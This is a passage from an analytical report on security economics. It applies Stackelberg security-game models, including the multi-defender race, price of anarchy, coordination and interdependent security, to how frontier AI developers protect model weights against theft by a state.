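Model outputs are easier to combine than weights. A firm can put answers from four models into one set of training data, but a state with two stolen models would have to run them separately or do further training to merge their abilities. Stealing a model is also a large commitment for a state, so a second model would have to add far more to justify another theft than to justify a few more subscriptions. A state could therefore reasonably treat the models as near-duplicates when it decides what to steal, even while its companies collect outputs from all of them.

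The agencies recommend that developers detect distillation, subtly alter their answers to suspected offenders and share intelligence. If these measures work, stealing weights will become more attractive, as Anthropic expects. In the example, if the alternative's value falls from 60 to 40, the gain from attacking rises from 20 to 30 at A and from 10 to 20 at B.

### Defending against a state with unknown values

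A planner who is unsure of the state's values can misjudge the benefit of hardening by using their averages. Suppose that B's model is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120 to a state with one attack. A's hardening saves 10 if the value is 80 and nothing if it is 120, so the expected saving is 5. But at B's average value of 100, the saving is zero. Averages can also overstate the saving. If B's model is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80, the average of 60 gives a saving of 20, while the expected saving is 15.

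Bier describes a model, developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender has to allow for this uncertainty. The simplest form has two targets. If an attack on target *i* succeeds, the attacker gains *a<sub>i</sub>* and the defender loses *d<sub>i</sub>*. If it fails, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses nothing. The defender knows its own losses but has only a probability distribution for the attacker's values. It chooses how much to spend on protecting each target, which determines the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that an attack would succeed. Each extra unit of spending lowers these probabilities by less than the one before, and no finite amount reduces them to zero. The attacker sees how well each target is protected and attacks the one with the higher expected value, *a<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>*.

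The attacker still makes a definite choice, but the defender can predict only how likely each choice is, so displacement looks gradual to the defender. For example, suppose a planner thinks B's model could be worth anything from 60 to 120 to the state, with every value equally likely. A's model is worth 100 as before, and C is never the best target.

| Chance of success at A | Probability that the state attacks A | State's average gain | Overall chance of a theft |
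|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 51.7 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 45 | 50% |

Cutting the chance of success at A from 0.5 to 0.4 halves the probability that the state attacks A. After another cut of the same size, the state attacks B whatever value it places on B's model, and the overall chance of a theft returns to 50%. If all thefts do equal harm, the planner should stop at 0.4, even if further hardening is free. A planner who knew the state's values would do best to stop just before the state switched to B, but one who is uncertain about them accepts some risk that the state will attack B instead in return for making A safer.

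In earlier models, a defender usually did best to concentrate on one target or a few. Uncertainty about the attacker gives the defender a reason to spread its effort, although it still leaves a target undefended if the target's value is low enough. Better intelligence about the attacker can raise or lower spending on a target, depending on whether the target turns out to be more or less attractive than the defender had thought.

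The results change when there are many targets. If a single defender is responsible for all of them and cannot tell them apart, it protects none once there are enough of them, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. If one target is more likely to be attacked than the rest, the best plan is to act as if it were the only one that mattered, even if the defender would rather lose it than one of the others. There are too few frontier developers for these results to apply among them, but they would apply to a government deciding whether to protect only a handful of frontier developers or hundreds of smaller AI companies as well.

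When the defender is unsure how much the attacker values each target, the best level of defence spending first rises and then falls as the attacker's opportunity cost increases. While the opportunity cost is low, raising it makes defence more worthwhile, because a given amount of protection is more likely to deter an attack altogether. Once it is high, an attack is already unlikely and extra defence would probably go unused. Bier points out that countries spend little on defending themselves against close allies.

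### Probability distributions and ranges

Experts can help the planner estimate the probability distribution, but they may find it easier to rank targets than to put numbers on them. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) uses partial rankings by experts to infer how much weight terrorists give to each attribute of a target. For AI models, the attributes might include skill at hacking, skill at biology and the cost of running the model.

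The airport police's program allowed for a small number of attacker types. *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe) extends the approach to attackers whose payoffs follow a continuous distribution. Its best method draws thousands of possible attackers at random and works out which target each would strike. It then adds coverage in small steps, each time to the target where it helps the defender most. It also calculates how much extra coverage would make each attacker switch to its second choice. A state that values the models at 100, 80 and 50 would switch from A to B once A added 0.1 units of coverage. A state that valued B's model at 120 would start at B and switch to A once B added about 0.08.

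Kiekintveld and colleagues compared several such methods with a plan based on the attacker's average payoffs. In games with five targets, the plan based on averages did extremely badly, often worse than covering all targets equally. This is probably because such a plan makes the targets equally attractive to an attacker with average payoffs, so almost any error in those values can send the attacker to the target the planner least wants attacked.

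Even a probability distribution may be too hard to estimate. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, need only the lowest and highest plausible value of each payoff. They calculate the attacker's lowest plausible gain at each target. The largest of these is a gain the attacker can be sure of, so the attacker might choose any target whose highest plausible gain is at least that large. The defender sets its coverage to get the best result it can if the attacker chooses whichever of these targets would harm the defender most.

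Suppose that A's model is worth between 90 and 110 to the state, B's between 60 and 100, and C's between 40 and 60. With the original defences, the state can be sure of at least 45 by attacking A. It could gain up to 50 from B but no more than 36 from C, so it might attack A or B. After A hardens its defences, the state can be sure of only 30, by attacking B. It could gain up to 36 from C but no more than 22 from A, so it might attack B or C. Depending on the true values, A's hardening could save anything from 0 to 25.

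In tests by Kiekintveld and colleagues, planning for the worst case slightly reduced the defender's payoff when the attacker's values were as expected, but guaranteed a minimum payoff over the whole range. The method also did well in games where the values followed a known distribution. It was slightly better than random sampling when all values in the range were equally likely, and slightly worse when they followed a bell curve. A planner who can give only rough ranges for a state's valuations might therefore lose little by using them.

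Worst-case planning is harder for separate developers because, as Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) observe in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, the worst case for one defender may be good for another. For example, developer A might fare worst against a state that values A's model at 110 and B's at 60, while developer B fares worst against one that values B's at 100 and A's at 90. If each prepared for its own worst case, they would be defending against different states. Mutzari and colleagues instead assign every target a probability of attack that changes smoothly with the attacker's gains, so a small error in the estimated values causes only a small error in the predicted attacks.

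All of these methods assume the state knows what each model is worth to it, but the value of a stolen model may depend on later events, such as the release of a better one or a shortage of chips. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies attackers who dislike this kind of risk. Suppose two futures are equally likely. A's model is worth 160 in the first and 40 in the second, and B's is worth 40 in the first and 160 in the second, so each is worth 100 on average. A state that divides its effort equally between them can expect the same return in both futures, which a cautious state would prefer to a gamble on one model. In Sinha's experiments with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets. If A hardened its defenses, it might divert only part of such a state's effort against it.

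### When the harm differs from the state's valuation

The effects of several thefts may add up differently for the state than for those they harm. If the models are duplicates to a state with three attacks, hardening A reduces the state's expected gain by 13.5. The developers' losses still add up, because B loses its exclusive hold on its model whether or not the state also has A's. If each developer would lose as much as the state values its model, hardening A reduces their combined expected loss by 30. Third parties may care mainly about whether the state has any frontier model. If they would suffer harm of 100 once it has at least one, hardening A reduces their expected harm by only 6, from 90 to 84.

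When the state makes one attack and the values are uncertain, the difference can decide which developer should harden its defenses. Suppose again that B's model is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120 to the state, and that a theft from A would cause harm of 100 and a theft from B would cause harm of 200. The planner can cut an attack's chance of success to 0.2 at only one of the two developers.

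| | State's average gain | Average expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original defences | 55 | 75 |
| A hardens | 50 | 100 |
| B hardens | 50 | 50 |

With the original defences, the state attacks A if it values B's model at 80 and attacks B if it values that model at 120. If A hardens, the state attacks B in both cases, and if B hardens, it attacks A in both. Either choice reduces the state's average gain by 5, so the state's gain alone gives a planner no reason to prefer one. But hardening A raises the expected harm by a third, while hardening B lowers it by a third.

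## When the other developers respond

In the running example, B and C kept their defences fixed while A hardened. In practice, a developer that becomes the state's best target has a reason to respond. Once A has cut an attack's chance of success to 0.2, the state's gain from an attack is 20 at A, 40 at B and 30 at C. B can raise its coverage from 0.5 to slightly above 0.625, which lowers the gain there to just below 30, so the state attacks C instead. C can then lower its own gain to slightly below B's, making B the best target again. If protection is cheap enough, B and C continue until both gains are just below 20, with coverage of about 0.75 at B and 0.6 at C, and the state returns to A.

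By then the state's gain has fallen to 20. That drop required extra coverage at B and C, which each developer added to send the state to the other. A is now the best target again, so it has a reason to harden further.

Where this stops depends on what protection costs and what each developer would lose from an attack. Working it out requires a game with several leaders, in which the developers choose their coverage at the same time and the state then observes that coverage and attacks. The developers are in equilibrium if none would gain by changing its own coverage, given the others' coverage and the state's response.

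### Ties among several defenders

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which settles ties between targets in the defender's favour, fails when there are several defenders. Lou and colleagues show why with two defenders, each of which would lose 1 in an attack and could protect its target at a tiny cost. If neither does, the two targets are equally attractive, and each defender assumes that the attacker will strike the other. Neither then sees a reason to protect its target, so this counts as an equilibrium. But the attacker is certain to strike one of them, and that defender could have avoided the loss at a tiny cost.

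A single defender can make the assumption that the attacker breaks ties in its favour hold by slightly reducing protection of the target it would rather lose, but a developer cannot do this because that target belongs to a rival.

Lou and colleagues assume instead that the attacker chooses among tied targets with equal probability. They call the result an *average-case Stackelberg equilibrium*. All defenders then expect the same behaviour from the attacker, and they can all be right.

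Gan and colleagues use a pessimistic rule for ties: if several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, each defender expects an attack on whichever is worst for that defender. They call an equilibrium under this rule a *Nash–Stackelberg equilibrium*, because the defenders play an ordinary simultaneous game among themselves and the attacker then responds. Suppose that five identical developers have no protection and that the victim of a theft would lose 10. Each developer expects to lose 2 if ties are broken at random, but 10 under the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic losses add up to 50, although the state can steal only one model. Mutzari and colleagues call the rule too pessimistic and unrealistic, since the attacker cannot strike several targets at once. Gan and colleagues defend it because it guarantees each defender a minimum payoff whichever target the attacker picks.

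In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, Song, Ling and Fang (2023) apply the pessimism only when a defender changes its coverage. The defenders agree on which of the tied targets the attacker strikes under their current coverage, but a defender that changes its coverage must assume that any tie that results is broken against it. If it could assume ties were broken in its favour, it could keep the same coverage, count that as a change, and expect the attacker to strike a different target.

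The two rules differ in how bad a tie is for a developer, but both give developers a reason to break a tie by becoming slightly safer than the others.

### The race to full coverage

The simplest model in Lou and colleagues' paper has *n* defenders with one target each. If an attack succeeds, the target's owner loses *v* and the others lose nothing. Full coverage of a target costs *c*, and a coverage of *q* costs *qc*. The attacker values all targets equally, so it strikes the one with the lowest coverage.

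In equilibrium, all developers must have the same coverage. A developer with more than the lowest coverage faces no attack, so it could save money by cutting its coverage a little and still face no attack.

Suppose every developer has the same coverage *q*, less than 1. The state attacks each with probability 1/*n* and succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, so each developer expects to lose (1 − *q*)*v*/*n*. A developer can avoid this entire loss by adding a tiny amount of coverage, because the state will then attack one of the others. The increase can be arbitrarily small, so the developer always gains by making it, and no common coverage below 1 can be an equilibrium.

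The only remaining candidate for an equilibrium is full coverage by everyone, at a cost of *c* each. A developer that drops to a lower coverage *q* becomes the state's only choice. It saves (1 − *q*)*c* but expects to lose (1 − *q*)*v*, so it gains by dropping only if *v* is less than *c*. In that case the game has no equilibrium. Otherwise, full coverage by everyone is the only equilibrium.

The calculation is different for the developers as a group, because the state makes one attack whatever they do. If each has coverage *q*, together they expect to lose (1 − *q*)*v* and spend *nqc*. Full coverage saves the group *v* compared with none and costs *nc*, so it is worthwhile only if *v* is at least *nc*. Otherwise the group does best with no protection.

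For example, suppose there are five developers, a theft costs its victim 10, and full coverage costs 4.

| Coverage at every developer | Spending by each | Expected loss of each | Total cost to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

At every level below full coverage, a developer can avoid the loss in the third column by choosing slightly more coverage than the rest. The others then do the same, and each of the five ends up spending 4 to avoid an expected loss of 2. Their total cost is 20, while the lowest attainable is 10. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost when defenders act separately divided by the lowest total cost attainable, so here it is 2. In general, it is *nc*/*v* when *v* lies between *c* and *nc*. It is 1 when *v* is at least *nc*, because the race then ends at the level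 with the lowest total cost.

If full coverage costs more than a theft, the race never settles. Suppose full coverage costs 16 and a theft costs 10. As the developers raise their common level of coverage, each one's spending approaches 10, and eventually one does better to give up protection and accept the theft. The others can then cut their coverage almost to zero and still be better protected than that developer. It can then rejoin cheaply, and the race starts again.

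Lou and colleagues therefore look for the closest thing to an equilibrium, which minimizes the most that any defender could gain by changing its coverage. They prove that this happens when every target has a coverage of *v*/*c*, here 0.625. Each developer then spends 10 on protection and expects to lose another 0.75. It could save almost 0.75 by going slightly above the others, or exactly 0.75 by dropping its protection altogether. The five developers' total cost is 53.75, more than five times the optimum of 10.

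### More models and other losses

A developer may have several frontier models to protect. If each defender has *k* targets, Lou and colleagues find that full coverage of all of them is the only possible equilibrium and that it exists only if *v* is at least *kc*. A defender that stops protecting its targets saves the cost of covering all *k* but loses only one, since the attacker strikes once. With two models per developer in the previous example, where full coverage costs 4 per model, each developer spends 8 and the total is 40, so the price of anarchy is 4. With three models, protecting them all would cost 12 to avoid a loss of 10, so there is no equilibrium. The closest approximation to one is a coverage of 0.83, and the price of anarchy is about 5.2. With more models, it rises very slowly and never exceeds *n* + 1, or 6 with five developers.

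In these two models, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of developers, with no upper limit. Lou and colleagues then consider a more general model, in which a defender may also lose something when an attack fails or when its target is not attacked at all. Full coverage is still the only possible equilibrium, but it is slightly harder to sustain because even a fully covered developer bears a share of the cost of failed attacks. Suppose that full coverage costs 9, a theft costs 10, and a failed attack costs 3 for investigation and rebuilding systems. If all five developers have full coverage, each spends 9 and expects to lose 0.6 to a failed attack. A developer that gave up its protection would lose 10, which is more than 9.6, so each keeps its protection. If full coverage cost 9.5, keeping it would cost 10.1 in total and the equilibrium would disappear, although it would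 survive if failed attacks cost nothing.

In the general model, the price of anarchy approaches a fixed limit as the number of defenders grows, except when the owner of an unattacked target loses exactly nothing. This surprised Lou and colleagues because the simpler models had seemed harmless special cases. The next table takes the example in which a theft causes a loss of 10 and full coverage costs 4, and adds a loss of 1 for each developer, whether or not the state attacks it.

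| Developers | Price of anarchy, no fixed loss | Price of anarchy, fixed loss of 1 each | Amount wasted, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | 3.3 | 70 |
| 100 | 40 | 4.5 | 390 |

With the fixed loss, the price of anarchy never exceeds 5, but the developers waste just as much money as before. The fixed loss adds the same amount to the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, which brings their ratio closer to 1 but leaves the difference between them unchanged. A bounded price of anarchy therefore doesn't mean that the waste is small. The limit also matters little because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

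### Defenders who can protect any target

Lou and colleagues let each defender protect only its own targets. In Gan and colleagues' game, any defender can protect any target, as when several countries patrol the same waters, but the defenders disagree about which targets matter most. This game fits governments that help secure AI companies better than it fits the companies themselves. Two allied governments might both be willing to protect developers A, B and C, while each cares most about the developer in its own country.

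An exact equilibrium may not exist in this game either, because a defender may always be able to gain from a further, smaller change. Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a given game has an exact equilibrium is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large game. Their proof uses a puzzle known to be hard, in which the solver must choose from a list of three-item groups so that each item appears exactly once. They turn any such puzzle into a security game that has an equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution, so a quick way to tell which games have an equilibrium would also solve the puzzle quickly. The difficulty grows with the number of targets and defenders, so it would hardly matter for three developers.

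Approximate equilibria always exist. For any positive number, however small, the defenders have a set of strategies from which none can gain more than that number by changing only its own. Gan and colleagues also give a fast method for finding the strategies that these equilibria approach as the number shrinks to zero.

In the simplest case, the method extends the comparison with water in connected tanks. The defenders take turns, and each protects the targets where an attack would hurt it most first, up to a common level. The method adjusts this level so that reaching it uses up all the protection. The attacker then strikes the last target to receive any. A defender could draw the attack elsewhere only by removing protection from another target. This would not help, because it has protected only targets that matter at least as much to it as the one under attack.

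This result requires every defender to prefer that an attack on any target fails. Gan and colleagues say that approximate equilibria may not exist if some defender wants an attack on one of the targets to succeed. Commercial rivals might not meet this condition, because a developer could benefit from a theft that damaged a competitor's business.

An equilibrium may not exist when one measure protects several targets at once. Song and colleagues give an example with four targets arranged in a square. One defender protects rows and prefers attacks on one diagonal, while the other protects columns and prefers attacks on the other diagonal. If the protection within each row and column is slightly uneven, one defender can always gain by shifting its effort to move the attack, so there is no equilibrium. With two defenders, an equilibrium always exists if each may choose to protect some targets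 less than it could.

### Attempts to coordinate

Separate defenders may waste protection by duplicating it. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two ships that each visit the same place half the time. At least one is there 75% of the time if they choose their times independently, and all the time if they take turns. The paper examines whether a coordinator could take over the defenders' resources and allocate them better.

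Ideally, such an arrangement would be efficient, meaning that no other allocation would help one defender without hurting another. It would also leave each defender at least as well off as acting alone, and no defender could gain by lying about its losses. The paper proves that no arrangement can meet all three conditions. With three or more targets, the last two conflict even without the first.

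The proof uses a theorem about voting. If there are at least three options, any of them can win, and no voter ever gains by lying, then one voter must decide every outcome. In the security game, the voters are the defenders and the options are the targets that the attacker might strike. A coordinator that ensures no defender gains by lying would therefore have to let one defender decide every time, and some of the others would do better on their own.

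A coordinator that already knows the defenders' true losses and controls their resources can satisfy the first two conditions with a fairly simple calculation. The paper gives a case in which a coordinator that can only recommend what each defender should do has no recommendation that is efficient, leaves every defender better off than acting alone, and gives none of them a reason to disobey.

Anyone who tried to coordinate AI developers would face these obstacles too. Each developer could claim that the theft of its own model would be the worst outcome, and nobody else could easily check. The benefit of coordination would be different, however, because developers guard separate models and have no overlapping patrols to rearrange. They could save money only by stopping the race or by spending on one another's security.

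Mutzari, Gan and Kraus reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*. They let defenders form coalitions that pool their resources, and prove that there is always a joint strategy under which a coalition of all the defenders is stable, meaning that no group can leave and be sure that all its members will gain. A fast algorithm can find such a strategy.

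The stability depends on the remaining defenders taking revenge whenever a group leaves, by choosing a strategy that makes at least one of the leavers regret it, even if this hurts themselves. Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that this threat may not be credible. In their 2022 paper on robust solutions, they show that a stricter kind of stability, which does not rely on this sort of revenge, may be impossible. Their example has four defenders in two pairs. Either pair could leave and secure a payoff of at least 4 for each member, but no arrangement gives all four defenders that much.

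The 2022 paper allows for small errors by using attack probabilities that change smoothly, so exact ties no longer matter. Mutzari and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria and stable coalitions then exist, and that both remain approximately valid when the estimates are slightly wrong. They give fast methods for finding both and report that the new solutions can be substantially better for the defenders than the old ones.

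Whether developers agree to lower or raise their protection probably matters more than the form of the agreement. The five developers in the example could save a total of 10 by agreeing to do without protection. But any one of them could break the agreement by adding a coverage of 0.01, which would cost 0.04 and avoid an expected loss of 2. An agreement on full coverage would enforce itself, because the state would attack any developer that lowered its coverage. People outside the industry would also prefer full coverage, because the state is certain to steal a model if no developer has protection.

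### Testing the prediction of over-investment

Lou and colleagues find that independent defenders tend to over-protect their targets, and Bono reaches a similar conclusion in an informal argument about private defence. Yet the leading AI developers remain below the security level designed to stop ordinary state operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. Public commitments are only a rough guide to a company's defences, but this evidence does not suggest that a security race has led to full coverage at every developer.

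This doesn't prove that developers spend too little. In the example with five developers, even a coverage of 0.1 is too much, because the best coverage for the group is zero. The evidence does count against the mechanism, in which any developer short of full coverage gains by having slightly more coverage than the rest. The race may have only just begun. OpenAI's recruitment from the CIA and Anthropic's six-week delay could be early signs of it, but they could equally be signs that the two companies had simply become more worried about theft.

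The model may also be wrong about developers because one or more of its assumptions are false. It assumes that the attacker can see the defences, that the targets are equally valuable, that developers can buy coverage in small increments and can afford full coverage, and that each developer bears the whole loss from a theft.

If the state could not see the developers' defences and chose one of the five at random, full coverage would reduce a developer's expected loss by 2 but cost it 4, so none would buy any. In general, a developer would buy full coverage only if *v*/*n* were at least *c*, the same condition under which its coverage would benefit the group. Over-investment therefore depends on the attacker's ability to compare defences.

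However, a little visibility is enough to bring the race back. Suppose the state learns everyone's coverage with probability *s* and otherwise attacks at random. In the example, full coverage by all five developers is an equilibrium whenever *s* is at least 0.25. A capable intelligence service could probably do at least that well for some of the defences, so poor visibility alone is a weak explanation. The model's attacker also notices the smallest difference between two developers, which no real state could do, and this may matter more.

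Anthropic's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the race. A company that mainly wanted to divert the state to other developers would have little reason to announce, as Anthropic did in August 2026, that its protections do not cover sophisticated state attacks.

In Bono's account, the attacker chooses the company with the highest expected value, which isn't necessarily the weakest. A bank with moderate defences may be a better target than a small firm with hardly any. This could explain why security is uneven. If the state would gain 40 from attacking either A or B, a developer whose model is worth 30 to it needs no protection.

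Differences in value can also prevent an equilibrium. Suppose that full coverage costs 60 at each of A, B and C, and that a theft would cost A 100, B 80 and C 50, with the state gaining the same amount. A and B would both pay 60 to avoid a certain theft, but C would not. If C gives up its protection, the state can gain 50 by attacking it, so A and B can keep the state away with coverage just above 0.5 and 0.375 respectively. C can then divert the attack by adding a little coverage, and the race begins again. One less valuable model is therefore enough to rule out full coverage everywhere. But A and B have to respond whenever C rejoins the race, so unequal values explain the weak security of smaller developers better than that of the leaders.

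**Affordable full coverage.** No developer can buy a coverage of 1 against a determined state. RAND judged in 2024 that the security level meant to stop top-priority operations was not yet possible. This limit would not by itself prevent a race. If the best available coverage were 0.6, all five developers in the example would buy it and stop there. If this limit explained real developers' low security, they would already have bought all the protection available, but they have yet to adopt many of the measures RAND describes for the next level down.

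The size of the improvements may matter more. The race depends on small, cheap improvements, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closing the gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. Suppose that each of the five developers must either buy full coverage for 4 or have none. If nobody has coverage, each developer expects to lose 2, so none will pay 4 to avoid that loss. If everyone has it, a developer that gave it up would save 4 and lose 10, so all five keep it. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an industry that starts without protection can stay unprotected.

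According to the same report, developers also lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Deterrence may cost more than it is worth, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model. Large steps and high costs together plausibly explain why companies have stopped at defences against criminals, which are much cheaper than defences against states.

The race also weakens if a developer loses little when a state copies its model. Suppose each theft does 50 in harm, with the developer bearing 2 and people outside the industry bearing the rest. Full coverage still costs 4, more than the developer would lose, so there is no equilibrium. The closest approximation is a coverage of 0.5. Each developer then spends 2, for a total of 10, and half of the state's attacks succeed, for an expected harm of 25. Spending and expected harm together come to 35, whereas full coverage everywhere would cost 20.

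The same rivalry now produces too little protection. Each developer still tries to be slightly safer than the others, but none will spend more than it stands to lose. Under-investment requires a private loss that is small compared with the cost of protection and a total harm that is large compared with the cost of protecting everyone. The second condition matters because, if the total harm were 10 instead of 50, a coverage of 0.5 would cost 15 in all and no coverage would cost only 10.

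Frontier models probably meet both requirements, at least when they could help a state attack computer networks or build weapons. The whole-loss premise is therefore the most doubtful of the four, and its failure is the best single explanation for the developers' weak defences. The large steps between security levels make the problem worse, because moving up a level may take years and a company that expects to lose little will not start such a project.

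Losses can also spread among the defenders. De Witte, Frasca and Overvest (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, study a network whose members hold one another's confidential information. When an attacker picks its target strategically, members invest too much in protection if they share little and too little if they share a lot. The risk from an attack is highest when they share a lot.

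Lou and Vorobeychik, in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, suggest that taxes or penalties might correct the defenders' incentives. In their model, these would have to discourage protection. If most of the harm from a stolen AI model falls on outsiders, a penalty would instead have to make weak security more expensive. In the last example, a developer that had to pay for the full harm of 50 would be willing to spend 4 to prevent a theft. The race would then end with all five developers at full coverage, which in this case is also the best outcome for everyone else.

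## Losses and weaknesses that developers share

A state that steals B's model may give it to a domestic company that competes with both A and B. An attacker who breaks into a supplier that A and B share may reach both developers. The models so far exclude these possibilities by assuming that a theft harms none of the victim's rivals and that a state can reach a developer's model only through that developer's own defences. Either possibility reduces what A gains by diverting the attacker to B.

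### Losses from a theft at a rival

Suppose that A loses 100 if the state steals A's model and 60 if it steals B's. With the original defences, A expects to lose 50. After A hardens, the state attacks B with a 0.5 chance of success, so A expects to lose 30. Hardening is therefore worth 20 to A, compared with 50 when a theft from B did not harm A. At a price of 25, A would harden in the earlier case but not in this one.

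Refusing to pay 25 for hardening is right for the developers as a group, because moving the attack from A to B saves them only 10. But the same reluctance harms them when hardening might also make the state give up. In the next example, the victim of a theft loses as much as the state gains, and under shared losses each of the other two developers also loses 60. The state's opportunity cost is equally likely to be 35 or 45. If A hardens, the state attacks B when that cost is 35 and stops attacking when it is 45.

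| Benefit of A's hardening | State moves to B | State gives up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A, no shared losses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| To all three developers, no shared losses | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| To A, shared losses | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| To all three developers, shared losses | 10 | 110 | 60 |

If the hardening costs 40 and there are no shared losses, A over-invests by buying it, since the three developers together gain only 30. With shared losses, A under-invests by turning it down, since the three would together gain 60. Shared losses reduce A's reward for diverting the state to another developer and increase what B and C gain when no theft happens.

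Harm to the public doesn't affect A's decision, because A bears none of it whether the state robs A or B. If every theft also did 100 in harm to outsiders, the average benefit to everyone of A's hardening would rise from 60 to 85, but its benefit to A would still be 35. Regulation could turn part of the public harm into a shared loss if any theft led to strict new rules for the whole industry. A law that made only the robbed developer pay would instead give A a stronger reason to divert the state to B.

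Shared losses don't necessarily stop the race to be slightly safer than everyone else. Suppose there are five identical developers, and a theft costs the victim 10 and each of the others 6. If none of them has any protection, a developer that adds a tiny amount of coverage saves 0.8, compared with 2 if there were no shared losses. That is still more than the tiny amount of coverage costs, so the race continues to full coverage. But a theft now costs the group 34 rather than 10, so the 20 that the five spend on full coverage is worthwhile. The race is harder to start if protection comes only in large steps. If full coverage were the only option and cost 1, no developer would go first, because doing so would save it only 0.8, although all five could prevent a loss of 34 by spending 5.

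There are no good estimates of how much a developer loses when a state steals from a rival. For model weights, the shared part of the loss may be large. The victim keeps its own copy, so much of its loss comes from the state having a frontier model, which hurts the other developers too. If A lost 90 from a theft at B, diverting the state to B would be worth only 5 to A.

### Interdependent security

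An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still load a bomb that another airline accepted and transferred. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) builds a general model from this problem. It cites Pan Am flight 103, which was destroyed in 1988 by a bomb that came from another airline.

In the version with two identical firms, each can buy protection at a cost of *c*. An unprotected firm has probability *p* of suffering damage that starts on its own premises, which causes a loss of *L*. Protection removes this risk. An unprotected firm also has probability *q* of passing damage on to the other firm, even if the other firm is protected. A firm can suffer the loss only once. The table gives firm A's expected cost.

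| | B protected | B unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| A protected | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| A unprotected | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

If B has protection, A should buy it when *c* is less than *pL*. If B has none, A should buy only when

*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*).

The second limit is lower because A's protection is useless whenever damage would have come from B anyway. Similarly, hardening one developer is worth less if the attacker can steal a similar model from another.

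Kunreuther and Heal set *p* at 0.1, *q* at 0.2, *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 95. The two limits are then 100 and 80, so each firm wants protection only if the other has it. It is an equilibrium for both firms to buy protection, in which case each pays 95, and also for neither to buy it, in which case each has an expected loss of 280. If protection cost 150, neither firm would buy it whatever the other did, although both would be better off if they both bought it.

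With more firms, the result depends on how damage spreads. A bomb in a bag can blow up only one aircraft, but an intruder in a computer network may infect every machine. The table applies Kunreuther and Heal's formulas to both cases to show the most a firm would pay for protection when no other firm has any.

| Number of firms | Damage can reach one other firm | Damage can reach all the others |
|---|---|---|
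| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 64 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 41 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |

In the computer case, the amount approaches zero as the number of firms grows. Every firm may then leave itself exposed because the others have.

A tax on unprotected firms could give them a reason to invest in protection. With two firms and a protection cost of 95, the tax would have to exceed 15, the difference between that cost and what a firm would pay on its own. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require member airlines to screen all bags and refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. AI developers could similarly refuse to buy from suppliers that fall below an agreed standard.

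### Adding an attacker who chooses

The airline model has a fixed probability *p* and no attacker who chooses a target, so one firm's protection can only help the others. Kunreuther and Heal point out that in burglary, by contrast, a visible alarm sends the thief to another house. A state that steals AI models chooses its targets, but its attacks may also spread from one developer to another, so one developer's protection can both divert attacks to the others and reduce the spread of attacks to them.

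A simple model that combines the two shows how they interact. Suppose an attacker strikes one of two firms. The attack always succeeds against an unprotected firm, which loses 100, and always fails against a protected one. A successful attack spreads to the other firm with probability *q*, even if that firm is protected. If neither firm is protected, the attacker picks one at random.

If B is unprotected, buying protection reduces A's loss by 50(1 − *q*), because A avoids direct attacks but can still suffer from an attack on B. The firms' combined loss stays the same, since the attacker strikes B instead. If both firms buy protection, their combined loss falls by 100(1 + *q*).

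| Chance of spread | Cost at which both protect, as they should | Cost at which neither may protect, though both should | Cost at which both may protect, though neither should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 50 | none | 50 to 100 |
| 0.2 | below 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 to 100 |
| 0.8 | below 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 to 100 |

Without contagion, firms can err only by protecting too much. As contagion becomes more likely, firms may protect too little across a wider range of costs. At a contagion probability of 0.8, that range covers most of the table.

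### Contagion when the attacker sees the defences

In *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, Bachrach, Draief and Goyal model two defenders who each start with something worth 1 and can buy any amount of security *s*. An attack on a defender succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *s*), so one unit of security stops half of all attacks, two units stop two thirds, and no amount stops them all. The attacker sees both security levels, strikes one defender, and wants to destroy as many as possible. A successful attack spreads to the other defender with probability *q*, but still has to overcome that defender's security.

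The attacker always targets the less secure defender. If contagion is possible but not certain, no pair of fixed security levels is an equilibrium. Equal levels are not an equilibrium for the same reason as in the race to full coverage, and if the levels are unequal, at least one defender would gain by changing its own.

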